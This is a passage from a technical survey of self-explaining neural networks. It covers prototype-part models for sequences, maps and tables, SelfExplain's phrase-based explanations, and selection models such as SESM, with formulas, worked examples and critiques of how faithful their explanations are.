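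| Segment of the review | Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is terrible . | absolutely terrible . | 0.99 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| very disappointed . | is the worst | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| was nice but the | good. but the | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

This explanation identifies the matching words in both texts. It is more reliable than ProtoPNet's rectangle because a filter that covers three words produces a vector that depends only on those words. Stacking layers widens the segment each vector covers to l(w − 1) + 1 elements, where l is the number of layers and w is the window size. For example, three layers with a window of three cover seven words.

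Two segments can have high similarity without meaning the same thing. "Very disappointed" and "is the worst" share a sentiment but no words. In another example, the network matches "this item is terrible" with "stopped working at all" at a similarity of 0.84, although only the second phrase mentions a fault. The two phrases are nearly interchangeable for predicting the label.

A drawback of the fixed window is that it cuts some phrases in awkward places, as in the prototype "love it ! it". Also, because the maximum ignores where a segment occurs, the prototype layer cannot represent the order of distant segments. SCNpro can detect a shift from praise to complaint within five words, but ProSeNet's recurrent encoder can detect one across a whole sentence.

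For heart recordings, Ni and colleagues used windows of 30 and 50 readings (0.24 and 0.4 seconds). In their examples, normal beats and supraventricular ectopic beats, a kind of early beat, have similar overall shapes but differ at the start, where the matched segments are. For proteins, one prototype is a stretch of 30 amino acids with a weight of 4.26 for a family called MnmG. The matching stretch in one test protein differs from the prototype in four of the 30 positions and has a similarity of 0.996. All the neighbouring proteins they show belong to the same family.

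Ni and colleagues also ran ProSeNet with its trimming switched on. Its prototypes kept an average of 78% of the original signal on one set of heart recordings and 87% on another. They attribute this to ProSeNet comparing entire sequences. The result is also consistent with the published trimming formula, which has no term for length.

SCNpro also provides a practical test of projection. Its loss has a term that draws each prototype towards a real segment of its own class, much like Li and colleagues' evidence term. Without this term, accuracy fell from 97% to 73% on one set of heart recordings, from 96% to 85% on the other, and from 97% to 76% on proteins. Ni and colleagues attribute the drop to projection, which may move prototypes to unsuitable segments if training has not already brought them close to real ones. With the term, the projected network performed about as well as ordinary sequence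 models. In practice, this is stronger evidence that projection can be harmless than the theorem is, and it shows how much accuracy after projection depends on training the prototypes to lie near real data.

### Parts of maps and tables

A recording may contain several signals, such as a patient's pulse and blood pressure, so the designer has to decide whether a part includes all of them. In *ProtoTSNet* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025), a part is a stretch of time across every signal. The encoder typically has 32 branches, each of which receives a random subset of the signals, and a later layer mixes their outputs. The mixing weights help to estimate how much each signal matters, but the prototype still covers all the signals, including irrelevant ones.

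Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, define a part as one location in one channel. A geospatial dataset often consists of several maps of the same region, one for each variable, which they call channels. They keep the channels separate because cloud cover and wind speed have separate meanings in climate data, whereas the red, green and blue channels of a photograph together make up a colour. The informative pattern may also appear in one variable over Africa and in another over the Pacific.

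Their network passes each channel separately through the same encoder and compares the resulting grid with prototypes for that channel only. Like ProtoPNet, it calculates a similarity at each location and takes the maximum, using the same similarity formula. When absolute location matters, it multiplies each similarity by a learned number for that location, which can be negative, before taking the maximum. A pattern can therefore count as evidence over the Indian Ocean but not over the Pacific. A linear layer combines the results from all channels.

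Narayanan and Bergen first tested the design on synthetic images with three channels of handwritten digits. The correct label was the digit in the second channel if the digits in the second and third channels were on the right, and the digit in the third channel if they were on the left. The first channel was irrelevant. The network reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for a version whose prototypes spanned all three channels. Each prototype in that version had to match three unrelated digits at once, and most combinations are rare. The researchers designed this task around a channel-dependent rule, so the gap is weak evidence about performance on real data.

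The climate task was to identify the phase of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a pattern of clouds and rain that moves eastwards over the Indian and Pacific Oceans. The accuracies were much closer on this task: 55.3% with separate channels, 51.5% with joint prototypes and 52.5% for an ordinary network. For one day in phase 3, the strongest evidence was a pattern of heavy cloud over the Indian Ocean that resembled the one on 30 March 2014. The next strongest was a high-altitude wind pattern over the Pacific that resembled one from a different day, in phase 4. A joint prototype could not combine evidence from two days and two places. On satellite images of land use, accuracy was 92.6% with separate channels, 93.2% with joint prototypes and 94.5% for an ordinary network.

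These parts identify the variable precisely but the location only roughly. The climate encoder reduces each map to a 2-by-5 grid of cells, so each cell's share of the map spans about 52 degrees of longitude. To draw a prototype, Narayanan and Bergen use brute force to find all the pixels that feed into its cell. The resulting area is larger than ProtoPNet's rectangle would be, but more accurate.

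Tables are harder because their columns have no natural order. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object, while neighbouring columns in a patient's record may have nothing to do with each other. A network for tables must therefore learn which columns form a part. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, built a network called MEDIC that does this in several steps:

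1. It divides each continuous measurement into three ranges with learned boundaries. During early training the boundaries are soft, so a value can belong partly to two ranges and gradient descent can adjust them. Later they become sharp.
2. It applies learned selection masks, each of which picks out a few ranges and yes-or-no entries. These form one part, such as "normal bilirubin and no enlarged liver".
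3. A small neural network turns each part into a vector, and MEDIC finds the smallest distance between each prototype and any of the patient's parts.
4. A linear layer turns these distances into class scores.

At the end of training, projection replaces each prototype with a part of a real patient's record. On a dataset of 312 patients with cirrhosis, a liver disease, MEDIC found 14 distinct parts. Some of its boundaries were medically sensible, such as one for the blood protein albumin at 3.7 grams per decilitre, close to the clinical lower limit of 3.5. MEDIC predicted about as well as standard methods.

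The explanations are less convincing. For one patient, MEDIC predicted death, and the most similar prototype had a similarity of 0.864, although at least three of its seven conditions are false for this patient. The prototype specifies a liver of normal size, but the patient's is enlarged, and the patient's triglycerides and one liver enzyme are below the specified ranges. The second prototype had a similarity of 0.846, although three of its four conditions are false. Karolczak and Stefanowski nevertheless list the absence of an enlarged liver among the signals that contributed to the prediction.

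This can happen because MEDIC compares vectors from a neural network instead of checking the conditions one by one. Two parts with different values can have similar vectors if that helps predict the outcome. The prototype reads like a rule, so a doctor would naturally assume that the patient satisfies it. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) themselves write in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that the extraction of prototypical parts "has not yet been successfully implemented in tabular data".

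## How does SelfExplain pick phrases from a sentence and from the training set?

Grammar groups the words of a sentence into phrases, and *SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses these phrases to explain a text classifier's predictions. It adds two layers to an ordinary classifier. The local layer scores the input's phrases by how much they matter for the predicted label, and the global layer retrieves phrases from the training set.

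### Phrases from a parser

A constituency parser is a program that divides a sentence into phrases, divides those into smaller phrases, and continues down to single words. The result is a tree. SelfExplain uses an existing neural parser and treats every phrase in the tree as a concept. For the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", a typical tree would contain these phrases:

- "pizza is good", which contains "pizza", "is good" and "good"
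- "service is extremely slow", which contains "service", "is extremely slow" and "extremely slow"

The praise and the complaint are therefore separate candidates. Nobody has to choose a phrase length in advance, and no fixed window cuts phrases in awkward places, as one did with SCNpro's "love it ! it".

Nested phrases overlap, so an explanation can repeat itself. For one film review, the published explanation lists "of the best films of the year", "of the year" and "the year". The phrases also don't always follow the grammar. SelfExplain picked "of heart" out of "kind of heart warming", probably because of a parsing error.

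Zhang, Gao and Ma (2022), in *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling*, note that the parse tree makes the concepts readable but limits the method to language. The method can't be applied to a heart recording, for example, because a recording has no grammar to parse. It also suits short texts best, and the sentences in Rajagopal and colleagues' five datasets averaged 10 to 23 words. When Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues (2022) adapted the local layer to long documents in *Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction via Interpretable Neural Networks*, they kept only the noun phrases because scoring every phrase would have taken too much computation.

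### From phrases to vectors

SelfExplain's encoder is a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each word's vector using the vectors of the other words. Rajagopal and colleagues used two transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet, that other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. If hᵢ is the final vector of word i, the vector of phrase j is the mean over its words:

uⱼ = (sum of hᵢ over the words in phrase j) / (number of words in phrase j)

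SelfExplain represents the whole sentence with u_S, the vector of a special token that stands for the entire input. Rajagopal and colleagues also tried the mean and the sum of the word vectors, and both worked about equally well.

A phrase's vector also contains information from the rest of the sentence, because the transformer mixes it in. In the pizza review, the vector for "good" may partly reflect the complaint that follows. Context helps a classifier, but a reader who sees "good" in an explanation can't tell how much of its score came from other words. SCNpro's segment vectors don't have this problem.

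### The local layer

An ordinary classification layer computes the label from the whole-sentence vector:

l_Y = softmax(W_y g(u_S) + b_y)

The function g is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W_y and b_y are learned weights and constants. The result, l_Y, contains a probability for each class, and SelfExplain predicts the most probable class, c.

The local layer then makes three calculations for each phrase:

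tⱼ = g(uⱼ) − g(u_S)

sⱼ = softmax(W_v tⱼ + b_v)

rⱼ = l_Y[c] − sⱼ[c]

SelfExplain subtracts the sentence's vector representation from the phrase's and uses the local layer's weights to convert the difference into class probabilities, sⱼ. The phrase's relevance score is the probability of the predicted class according to the full sentence minus its probability according to sⱼ. If these are 0.95 and 0.60, the relevance is 0.35. The explanation shows the phrases with the highest scores.

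### Does the score describe the sentence without the phrase?

Rajagopal and colleagues interpret sⱼ as the label distribution without the contribution of phrase j. If this is right, the relevance score makes sense, because a label that becomes much less probable without "extremely slow" must have depended on that phrase.

The formula doesn't clearly support this interpretation. Taking a phrase out of a sentence would suggest sentence minus phrase, but tⱼ is phrase minus sentence. The paper's wording is also inconsistent, because just before the formula it says the layer computes the contribution "solely" from the phrase. Joshi and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on SelfExplain, reuse the formula with the same ambiguity, describing the difference both as the input without the phrase and as a phrase-level representation.

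The reversed subtraction may be harmless, because the local layer learns its own weights. If training gives them the opposite sign, the two reversals cancel out. An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that g produces two numbers, one for praise and one for complaint, and that the main classifier uses them directly as the scores for "positive" and "negative". The pizza review has the values (1, 3), so the classifier labels it negative with a probability of 0.88. The local layer could then score two of its phrases in either of these ways:

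| Phrase | g(uⱼ) | tⱼ | Relevance with the main classifier's weights | Relevance with opposite weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extremely slow | (0, 4) | (−1, 1) | 0.88 − 0.88 = 0.00 | 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 |
| pizza is good | (3, 0) | (2, −3) | 0.88 − 0.01 = 0.87 | 0.88 − 0.99 = −0.11 |

With opposite weights, the complaint is the main reason for the negative label and the praise counts slightly against that label, as expected. With the main classifier's weights, the praise becomes the main reason and the complaint is irrelevant.

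Training probably favours the opposite weights to some extent. The whole-sentence vector carries the information about the label and appears in every tⱼ with a minus sign, so opposite weights can recover the label from it. However, the phrase vectors also carry information about the label, and they appear with a plus sign, which favours ordinary weights. The training loss does not guarantee either outcome.

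The published examples mostly look right. "Very charming" ranks high for a sentence that praises a film, and "falls flat" ranks high for one that criticises a film. One exception is a review that calls a film corny, schmaltzy and predictable but still heart-warming. SelfExplain correctly labelled it positive, but the top phrases were "corny", "schmaltzy" and "of heart". If the score measured the effect of removing a phrase, "corny" and "schmaltzy" should rank low, because the review would sound more positive without them.

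Even with the right sign, subtracting a phrase's vector differs from deleting the phrase. Deleting "not" from "not entertaining" and running the transformer again would change the vector for "entertaining", but subtracting the vector for "not" leaves the effect of "not" on the other words' vectors in place. Fanconi and colleagues' slower method avoids this by encoding the text again after every deletion, whereas SelfExplain scores all its phrases from a single pass.

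Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that the scores are still useful for finding phrases. They trained the local layer to predict a document's topic and kept every noun phrase with a positive relevance score. On three of four datasets, these phrases matched people's chosen keyphrases better than the output of six earlier methods did. Those methods also needed no labelled keyphrases. But none of the six returned every noun phrase, so the comparison doesn't show how much the relevance scores contributed.

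### The global layer

The global layer searches a concept store, which contains every phrase that the parser finds in the training set. Each stored phrase has a vector q, again the mean of its word vectors. The layer compares the whole-sentence vector with each stored phrase by cosine similarity:

d(u_S, q) = (u_S · q) / (‖u_S‖ ‖q‖)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The layer retrieves the K phrases with the highest similarity, and Rajagopal and colleagues used a K of 5 or 10.

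SelfExplain calls the retrieved phrases the "most influential" concepts, but it defines influence as cosine similarity and doesn't measure how the prediction would change if a phrase were missing from the training data. It converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, which preserves the ranking but keeps the probabilities close together. Because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, no phrase can be more than e², or about 7.4, times as probable as another. With 100,000 stored phrases, none could reach a probability of 0.01%.

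The stored vectors go out of date as training changes the model. Recomputing all of them at every step would be slow, so SelfExplain re-indexes the store after a fixed number of steps and uses slightly outdated vectors in between. ProSeNet updates its prototypes only occasionally for a similar reason. Unlike ProSeNet, SelfExplain does not need projection, because each stored vector already belongs to a real phrase.

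The search adds little to the time and memory needed for training. On a dataset of film-review sentences, the plain transformer completed 2.74 training steps per second, compared with 2.50 for SelfExplain with K = 5 and 2.20 with K = 1,000. Memory use rose by 3% with K = 5 and 7% with K = 1,000.

The disadvantage of storing everything is that no short list summarises what the model has learned. A reader can look through ProSeNet's 100 or 200 prototypes and see the same ones recur in many explanations. SelfExplain's global layer is global only in that it draws on the whole training set. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves SelfExplain out of its comparison of global concepts because each SelfExplain concept is a single piece of text, with no group of examples to summarise.

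### Training the three outputs together

Both explanation layers also learn to predict the label. The global layer combines the vectors of the retrieved phrases in a weighted sum and classifies the result:

l_G = softmax(W_u g(w₁q₁ + … + w_K q_K) + b_u)

The local layer adds up the label distributions of the individual phrases, leaving out the whole sentence, with learned weights:

l_L = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ

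SelfExplain therefore produces three predictions for each sentence: l_Y from the ordinary classifier, l_G from the retrieved phrases and l_L from the phrases of the input. The joint loss compares all three with the correct label:

L = αL_G + βL_L + L_Y

Each term is a cross-entropy, which is large when the correct label gets a low probability. Rajagopal and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1 for α and β and reported results with both at 0.1, so an error by the ordinary classifier counts ten times as much as an equal error by either explanation layer. Adding the layers did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

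This loss rewards phrases only for helping to predict the label. It has no term that keeps an explanation short or prevents overlapping phrases, and no counterpart to ProtoPNet's cluster cost, which draws parts of an image towards prototypes of the same class. The model can therefore retrieve phrases from negative reviews for a positive review without any direct penalty.

### From a sentence to its explanation

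In one published example, a review says a film "suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative". The parser divides the sentence into phrases, the transformer encodes it, and the ordinary classifier labels it negative. The local layer ranks "comprehensible" and "the lack of" highest, and the global layer retrieves "empty theatres" and "tumble weed" from the training set.

The local phrases come from the right part of the sentence, but neither is a complaint on its own, and "comprehensible" would normally be praise. The sentence is a complaint only because it combines them, which a list of separate phrases doesn't show. The retrieved phrases are suitably negative, since both suggest a film without an audience, but neither is about the story, so they are weak precedents for this criticism.

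The explanation also doesn't match phrases in one list to phrases in the other. The global layer searches with the vector of the whole sentence, not those of its individual phrases, so it doesn't pair "empty theatres" with "the lack of". SCNpro, unlike SelfExplain, matches phrases between the two texts.

Other retrieved phrases are harder to make sense of. These examples all come from negative reviews:

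| Review | A top local phrase | A retrieved phrase |
|---|---|---|
| it treats women like idiots | treats women like idiots | neither amusing nor dramatic enough to sustain interest |
| too much of the humor falls flat | falls flat | infuriating |
| nervous breakdowns are not entertaining | are not entertaining | mesmerizing portrait |
| very bad | very bad | held my interest |
| too slow, too long and too little happens | too long | very moving and revelatory footnote |

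The first two retrieved phrases fit their reviews, while the other three are praise. The reverse mismatch also occurs, as two positive reviews with little in common both retrieve "feel like you ate a reeses without the peanut butter", which sounds like a disappointment. These rows come from a list of 13 examples published by Rajagopal and colleagues, in which six reviews, on a plain reading, retrieve phrases of the opposite sentiment. The list is too short to show how often this happens in general, but it contains enough mismatches that they can't be dismissed as rare accidents.

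One possible cause is the way SelfExplain represents the stored phrases. According to the paper, their word vectors come from the model's embedding layer, which in a transformer usually means the first layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. The whole-sentence vector comes from the end of the network. If the first layer is the one used here, the search compares vectors from two different stages of processing, and a small angle between them need not mean that the texts are alike. Training can make the comparison useful for predicting labels even if the retrieved phrases don't make sense to a reader.

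Rajagopal and colleagues also looked at how explanations change when the input changes slightly. For "it's a very charming and often affecting journey", the top local phrases were "often affecting" and "very charming". When they removed "very" and added "of people" at the end, the top phrases became "of people" and "charming and often affecting". The retrieved phrases stayed the same, which the researchers present as a sign of stability. But the explanation is still unclear, because the retrieved phrases include "submerged" and "that extravagantly" as well as a more fitting one about "cinematic perfection".

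### The label does not pass through the explanation

SelfExplain always takes its label from l_Y, which the ordinary classifier computes from the whole-sentence vector. The local and global layers influence the label only during training, when all three losses adjust the same encoder. Deleting both layers after training would leave every label unchanged.

Removing "empty theatres" from SelfExplain's concept store could change the output of the global layer, but not the reported label. In Ming and colleagues' ProSeNet, removing a prototype can change the label, because the model computes its class scores only from the similarities to the prototypes.

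SelfExplain is a self-explaining model in the usual sense, since its architecture produces an explanation along with each prediction. But the explanation does not describe a step in calculating the label. In this respect, it resembles a post-hoc explanation that shares an encoder with the classifier.

Rajagopal and colleagues measured how often the three outputs agree, to show that the layers nevertheless reflect the prediction. They tested the XLNet version on film-review sentences and reported agreement as an F1 score, which is 100% when two sets of labels are identical. Compared with the ordinary classifier's labels, the local layer's scored 96.6% and the global layer's scored 100%. The researchers conclude that the concepts from both layers lead to the same predictions.

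High agreement is necessary for this conclusion, but it is weak evidence for the explanations. All three outputs are trained on the same correct labels, and on a two-class task, two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated. The explanation layers also use the vector that determines the label. The local layer subtracts it from every phrase, and the global layer uses it as its search query. Both layers can therefore reproduce the label without identifying the phrases responsible for it.

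The global layer's perfect score is particularly hard to reconcile with the retrieved phrases. If the agreement is as high in the model that produced the published examples, then "held my interest" helped the global layer label "very bad" as negative. The layer can do this because it classifies vectors, not the meanings a reader sees in the words. If the model regularly retrieves certain phrases for negative reviews, the layer can learn to associate them with the negative label, whatever they mean.

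Rajagopal and colleagues also tested whether the selected phrases alone are enough to predict the label, deleted top-ranked phrases from the input, and asked people to rate the explanations. Deletion is a more direct test of the local layer than agreement is, because it changes the text the ordinary classifier receives.

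## How can a network learn which elements of a sequence to select?

SelfExplain relies on a parser to find phrases, so it works only on language, and it does not compute its prediction from the explanation. The Self-Explaining Selective Model (SESM) by Zhang and colleagues instead learns which elements of a sequence to select, whether they are words or heart readings, and computes its prediction from the selected parts.

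SESM has several selection heads, which work in the same way but have different learned weights. Each head produces a selection mask, a list with a 1 for every element it selects and a 0 for every other element. An encoder turns the elements selected by head h into a vector c_h. A second network gives this part a non-negative weight p_h, and the output is a weighted sum:

output = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p_H c_H

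This is the template Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed for SENN, with the encoded parts as concepts and the weights as relevances. Selection is the hardest step to train. Researchers had worked on it for years in text classification, where a model usually made only one selection per text.

### One network selects, another predicts

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The first, called the generator, selects words from a text, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. The selected words are called a rationale. Nobody shows the generator which words to select, so it has to learn this from a loss with three terms:

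prediction error + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 otherwise. The second term counts the selected words. Without it, the generator could select the whole text, and the model would become an ordinary classifier. The third term counts switches between selected and unselected words, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

For a beer review that gives five stars for appearance, a suitable rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Lei and colleagues tested their model on 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96% of the words the model selected were in the marked sentences, compared with 81% for a model that ranked words by attention weights.

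The generator learns from the predictor's feedback, and the predictor learns from the words the generator selects, so poor performance by either can hinder the other's training. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call this a "chicken and egg" problem and argue that it is worse for small networks. To address it, they train a small model to imitate a larger one's selections as well as its predictions. In one of their examples, a small model misclassified a film review because of some negative remarks about a television adaptation. After learning from the larger model's selections, it classified the review correctly.

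### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks training

Gradient descent adjusts each number in a network according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. Suppose a generator gives every word a score and selects the words with scores above zero. Raising a word's score from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves the selection unchanged, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The selection changes abruptly at a score of zero, so the gradient does not exist there. Gradient descent therefore cannot determine whether to raise or lower the score.

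Selecting words at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be chosen, does not solve the problem by itself, because each outcome is still 0 or 1. In principle, one could average the loss over every possible mask. A seven-word review has 128 masks, but a hundred-word review has more than 10³⁰.

Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few masks for each text and made those with a low loss more likely. This method, known as REINFORCE, doesn't need a gradient through the choice, but its feedback is noisy. If a mask includes both "slow" and "the" and the prediction is good, both words become more likely to be selected, even if only "slow" helped. According to *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), the noise also increases with the number of choices.

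Jang and colleagues replace the hard choice during training with a smooth approximation. SESM uses a version for yes-or-no choices, the Gumbel-sigmoid, from Geng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Selective Mechanism Improve Self-Attention Networks?*:

mask value = sigmoid((e + G′ − G″) / τ)

Here, e is the element's score, τ is a positive number called the temperature, and G′ and G″ are independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. To produce each one, a computer draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(−log u).

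The noise makes the choice random, so the network trains on different selections. The computer draws the two numbers outside the network and then treats them as constants, so the mask value depends smoothly on e. The Gumbel distribution also gives the right odds, because e + G′ − G″ is above zero with a probability of exactly sigmoid(e). For example, an element with a score of 1 falls on the "select" side 73% of the time.

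The sigmoid replaces the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a slope, and the temperature sets how steep it is. The table shows the mask value for two noisy scores, with the gradient in brackets:

| Score plus noise | τ = 5 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 (0.05) | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.73 (1.97) |
| 2.0 | 0.60 (0.05) | 0.88 (0.10) | 1.00 (0.00) |

At a temperature of 5, both gradients are usable, but the network half-selects every element. At 0.1, the second element is fully selected, but its gradient has vanished, while the first element's gradient is very large. Keeping the temperature low throughout training therefore makes training erratic. Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature and gradually lowering it, and Dai and Goebel lower theirs from 5 to 0.1.

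Half-selected words also make the explanation unclear, because a reader can't tell what it means for a model to use 60% of a word. Dai and Goebel avoid them with the straight-through method, which rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 before the prediction but uses the gradient of the unrounded value for the update. The predictor then receives only whole words, though the gradient doesn't quite match the computation that produced the loss.

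After training, Geng and colleagues drop the noise and take the more probable action, which means selecting every element with a score above zero. In their comparison on English-to-German translation, the Gumbel method scored 28.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and REINFORCE scored 27.9.

Rationale models used the technique before SESM did. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) describes training Lei and colleagues' model with Gumbel noise to make it converge quickly and stably. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) avoid REINFORCE in a different way in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*. They draw each mask value from a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, stretch the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and then set values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1. Values in between still have a gradient.

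Their method also lets the designer set the share of the text to select. At 7%, 89.8% of the words it selected for a beer's palate came from the right sentences, compared with 80.5% for their reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' model.

### From pairwise attention to one score per element

The Gumbel-sigmoid needs a score for each element, which SESM computes using self-attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate words to one another. Self-attention multiplies each element's vector by two learned matrices to give a query and a key. The dot product of one element's query and another's key measures how relevant the second element is to the first. For N elements, these dot products form an N × N matrix, written QKᵀ.

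Geng and colleagues use such a table directly, so every word selects its own set of other words. This suits translation but not an explanation, which needs one decision about each element. SESM therefore multiplies the table by an extra learned projection W, which has N rows and one column:

scores = QKᵀW

Take the three words "service was slow" and suppose that W is (1, −1, 1):

| Word | Relevance of "service" | Relevance of "was" | Relevance of "slow" | Score | Probability of selection |
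|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| service | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| was | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| slow | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

The score for "service", for instance, is 0.5 − 0.0 + 2.0 = 2.5. Most of it comes from the word's relation to "slow", so the head can give high scores to words that belong together even when other words separate them. After training, this head would select "service slow".

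W has one entry for each position in the sequence, so N must be fixed and shorter sequences need padding. Each entry also applies to a position rather than a particular word, so adding "the" at the start of the review would shift all the words after it to different entries of W. This could change the selection even though the meaning is the same.

### Three heads and a seven-word review

In this invented example, an SESM with three heads processes the review "tasty pizza but the service was slow". To keep the arithmetic simple, each encoded part c consists of two numbers, a score for "negative" and a score for "positive".

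| Head | Mask | Selected part | c (negative, positive) | Weight p | Contribution pc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | tasty pizza | (0, 2) | 0.2 | (0.0, 0.4) |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 | service slow | (3, 0) | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.0) |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 | tasty but slow | (2, 1) | 0.3 | (0.6, 0.3) |

The contributions add up to 2.1 for "negative" and 0.7 for "positive", and softmax turns these totals into an 80% probability that the review is negative. The complaint about the service contributes most. Different heads can select some of the same words, as heads 1 and 3 do here, and a head can skip words between the ones it selects. Head 3 combines the first word with the last, which SCNpro's fixed window of a few words would miss.

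SESM encodes each part separately after selecting it. The vector for "tasty pizza" therefore can't encode the complaint in the surrounding words, whereas a phrase vector in SelfExplain can. The rest of the review can still affect c indirectly, because each head's selection depends on the whole sequence.

The weights are less transparent, since SESM computes them from the whole sequence, not just the selected parts. If the three parts stayed the same but the weights changed to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the totals would be 0.9 for "negative" and 1.5 for "positive", and the model would classify the review as positive with a probability of 65%. The reader would see that the praise now counts for more but not why, since a word that no head selected might have caused the change. In Lei and colleagues' model, by contrast, the second network receives only the rationale, so an unselected word can affect the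 prediction only by influencing which words are selected.

The parts and their weights determine SESM's output, so its explanation fully covers the last step. It doesn't explain how the model arrived at the weights, and neither does SENN's.

### Earlier models with several parts

A single rationale mixes all the evidence together. If it contains "tasty", "service" and "slow", the reader has to work out which words belong together and how much each group counts toward the prediction. SESM separates these groups, but it was not the first model to do so. Zhang and colleagues do not cite the research on rationales.

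*EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) selects one excerpt of adjacent words for each of several learned concepts. It then decides whether each concept is present and predicts the label from these yes-or-no decisions alone. In the paper's example, the model selects "retails sales bounced back" from a news story for one concept and "the government said" for another. A reader who recognises these concepts as economy and politics can understand why the model classifies the story as business.

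Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, came even closer to SESM. Their model, ConRAT, produces one mask per concept, encodes each selected part and adds up the results with learned weights. It also switches off concepts that a review doesn't mention. The designs differ mainly in what they can select and how they weight it:

| Model | What it selects | How it weights the parts |
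|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | one set of words, preferably in phrases | no separate weights |
| EDUCE | one excerpt of adjacent words per concept | fixed weights for each class |
| ConRAT | one run of adjacent words per concept, of a preset length | fixed weights, but absent concepts are switched off |
| SESM | any elements, for each head | weights computed for each input |

SESM selects several parts of the input instead of a single rationale, and each part comes from a head that has the same role in every input. Unlike ConRAT, SESM can skip elements and adapt its weights to the input. Zhang and colleagues also apply it to data other than text.

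That freedom is risky. Antognini and Faltings tried masks without a preset length, adding penalties to keep the selected words together, and got much worse results. They suspect the label alone was too weak a signal for the model to satisfy so many constraints. SESM also has to learn its free selections from the label, with the help of training terms for diversity, stability and locality.

Skipping words can also create a misleading phrase. From "the food was not bad and the waiter was good", a head could select "food not good", which contradicts the review. The mask is accurate because every selected word appears in the review, but a reader who sees only the extract would misunderstand the customer. Highlighting the selected words in the full text would reduce this risk.

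### Evidence for another label

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, one part of a Yelp review supports label 3 with a weight of 0.83, and another supports label 5 with a weight of 0.16. The second part shows the reader that the review also contains evidence for a higher rating, and that the model gave it much less weight. The two weights add up to 0.99, so if all the weights sum to 1, the remaining parts hardly count.

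SESM has to express contrary evidence in this way because its weights, unlike SENN's relevances, can't be negative. In one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's SENN examples, the concept for stylised 2s lowered the score for another digit. SESM's approach is easier to follow if each part clearly favours one label, because the reader only has to compare the weights. It works less well for a part like "tasty but slow", which contains evidence for both labels.

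Other models are designed to find contrary evidence. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains three competing networks for each class to find the evidence for and against a label. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses a single network that outputs the label and a separate mask for every class. The masks show the evidence for each label but don't divide it into recurring concepts such as food and service.

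SESM's heads are not trained to find evidence both for and against a label, and an experiment with ConRAT suggests that they may need to be. Antognini and Faltings used Amazon reviews in which customers had listed "pros" and "cons", which showed where the evidence on each side was. They used an F1 score, where 100% is a perfect match, to measure how well the selected words matched this evidence. With two concepts, ConRAT scored 24.6% for the evidence that supported the label but only 6.5% for the evidence against it. Training six concepts and keeping the two that overlapped least raised these scores to 36.6% and 23.6%. Chang and colleagues' method, which is trained to find both kinds, scored 24.2% and 32.2%. A network that selects several parts can therefore find contrary evidence without being trained to, but not reliably.

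### How a head acquires a meaning

A head starts with random weights and no assigned meaning. Training makes it select whatever helps the prediction, and people have to work out afterwards what its selections have in common. Zhang and colleagues do this by placing side by side subsequences that the same head selected from different training examples. If head 2 selects "service slow", "waited an hour" and "rude waiter" from three reviews, a reader can conclude that it stands for complaints about the service. When the same head selects "ignored our table" from a new review, the reader already knows what kind of evidence this is.

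Zhang and colleagues present heads numbered 1 to 8 for heartbeats. Most people can't interpret a stretch of a heart recording, so the comparison matters even more than for text. Suppose all the stretches that head 3 selects show the tall spike in the middle of a beat, while those from head 5 show the small wave before it. A cardiologist could then name the two heads and check whether these are the right places to look for the predicted disorder. But if head 3 selected a spike in one recording and a flat stretch in the next, it would have no clear meaning, even if it helped the prediction a lot.

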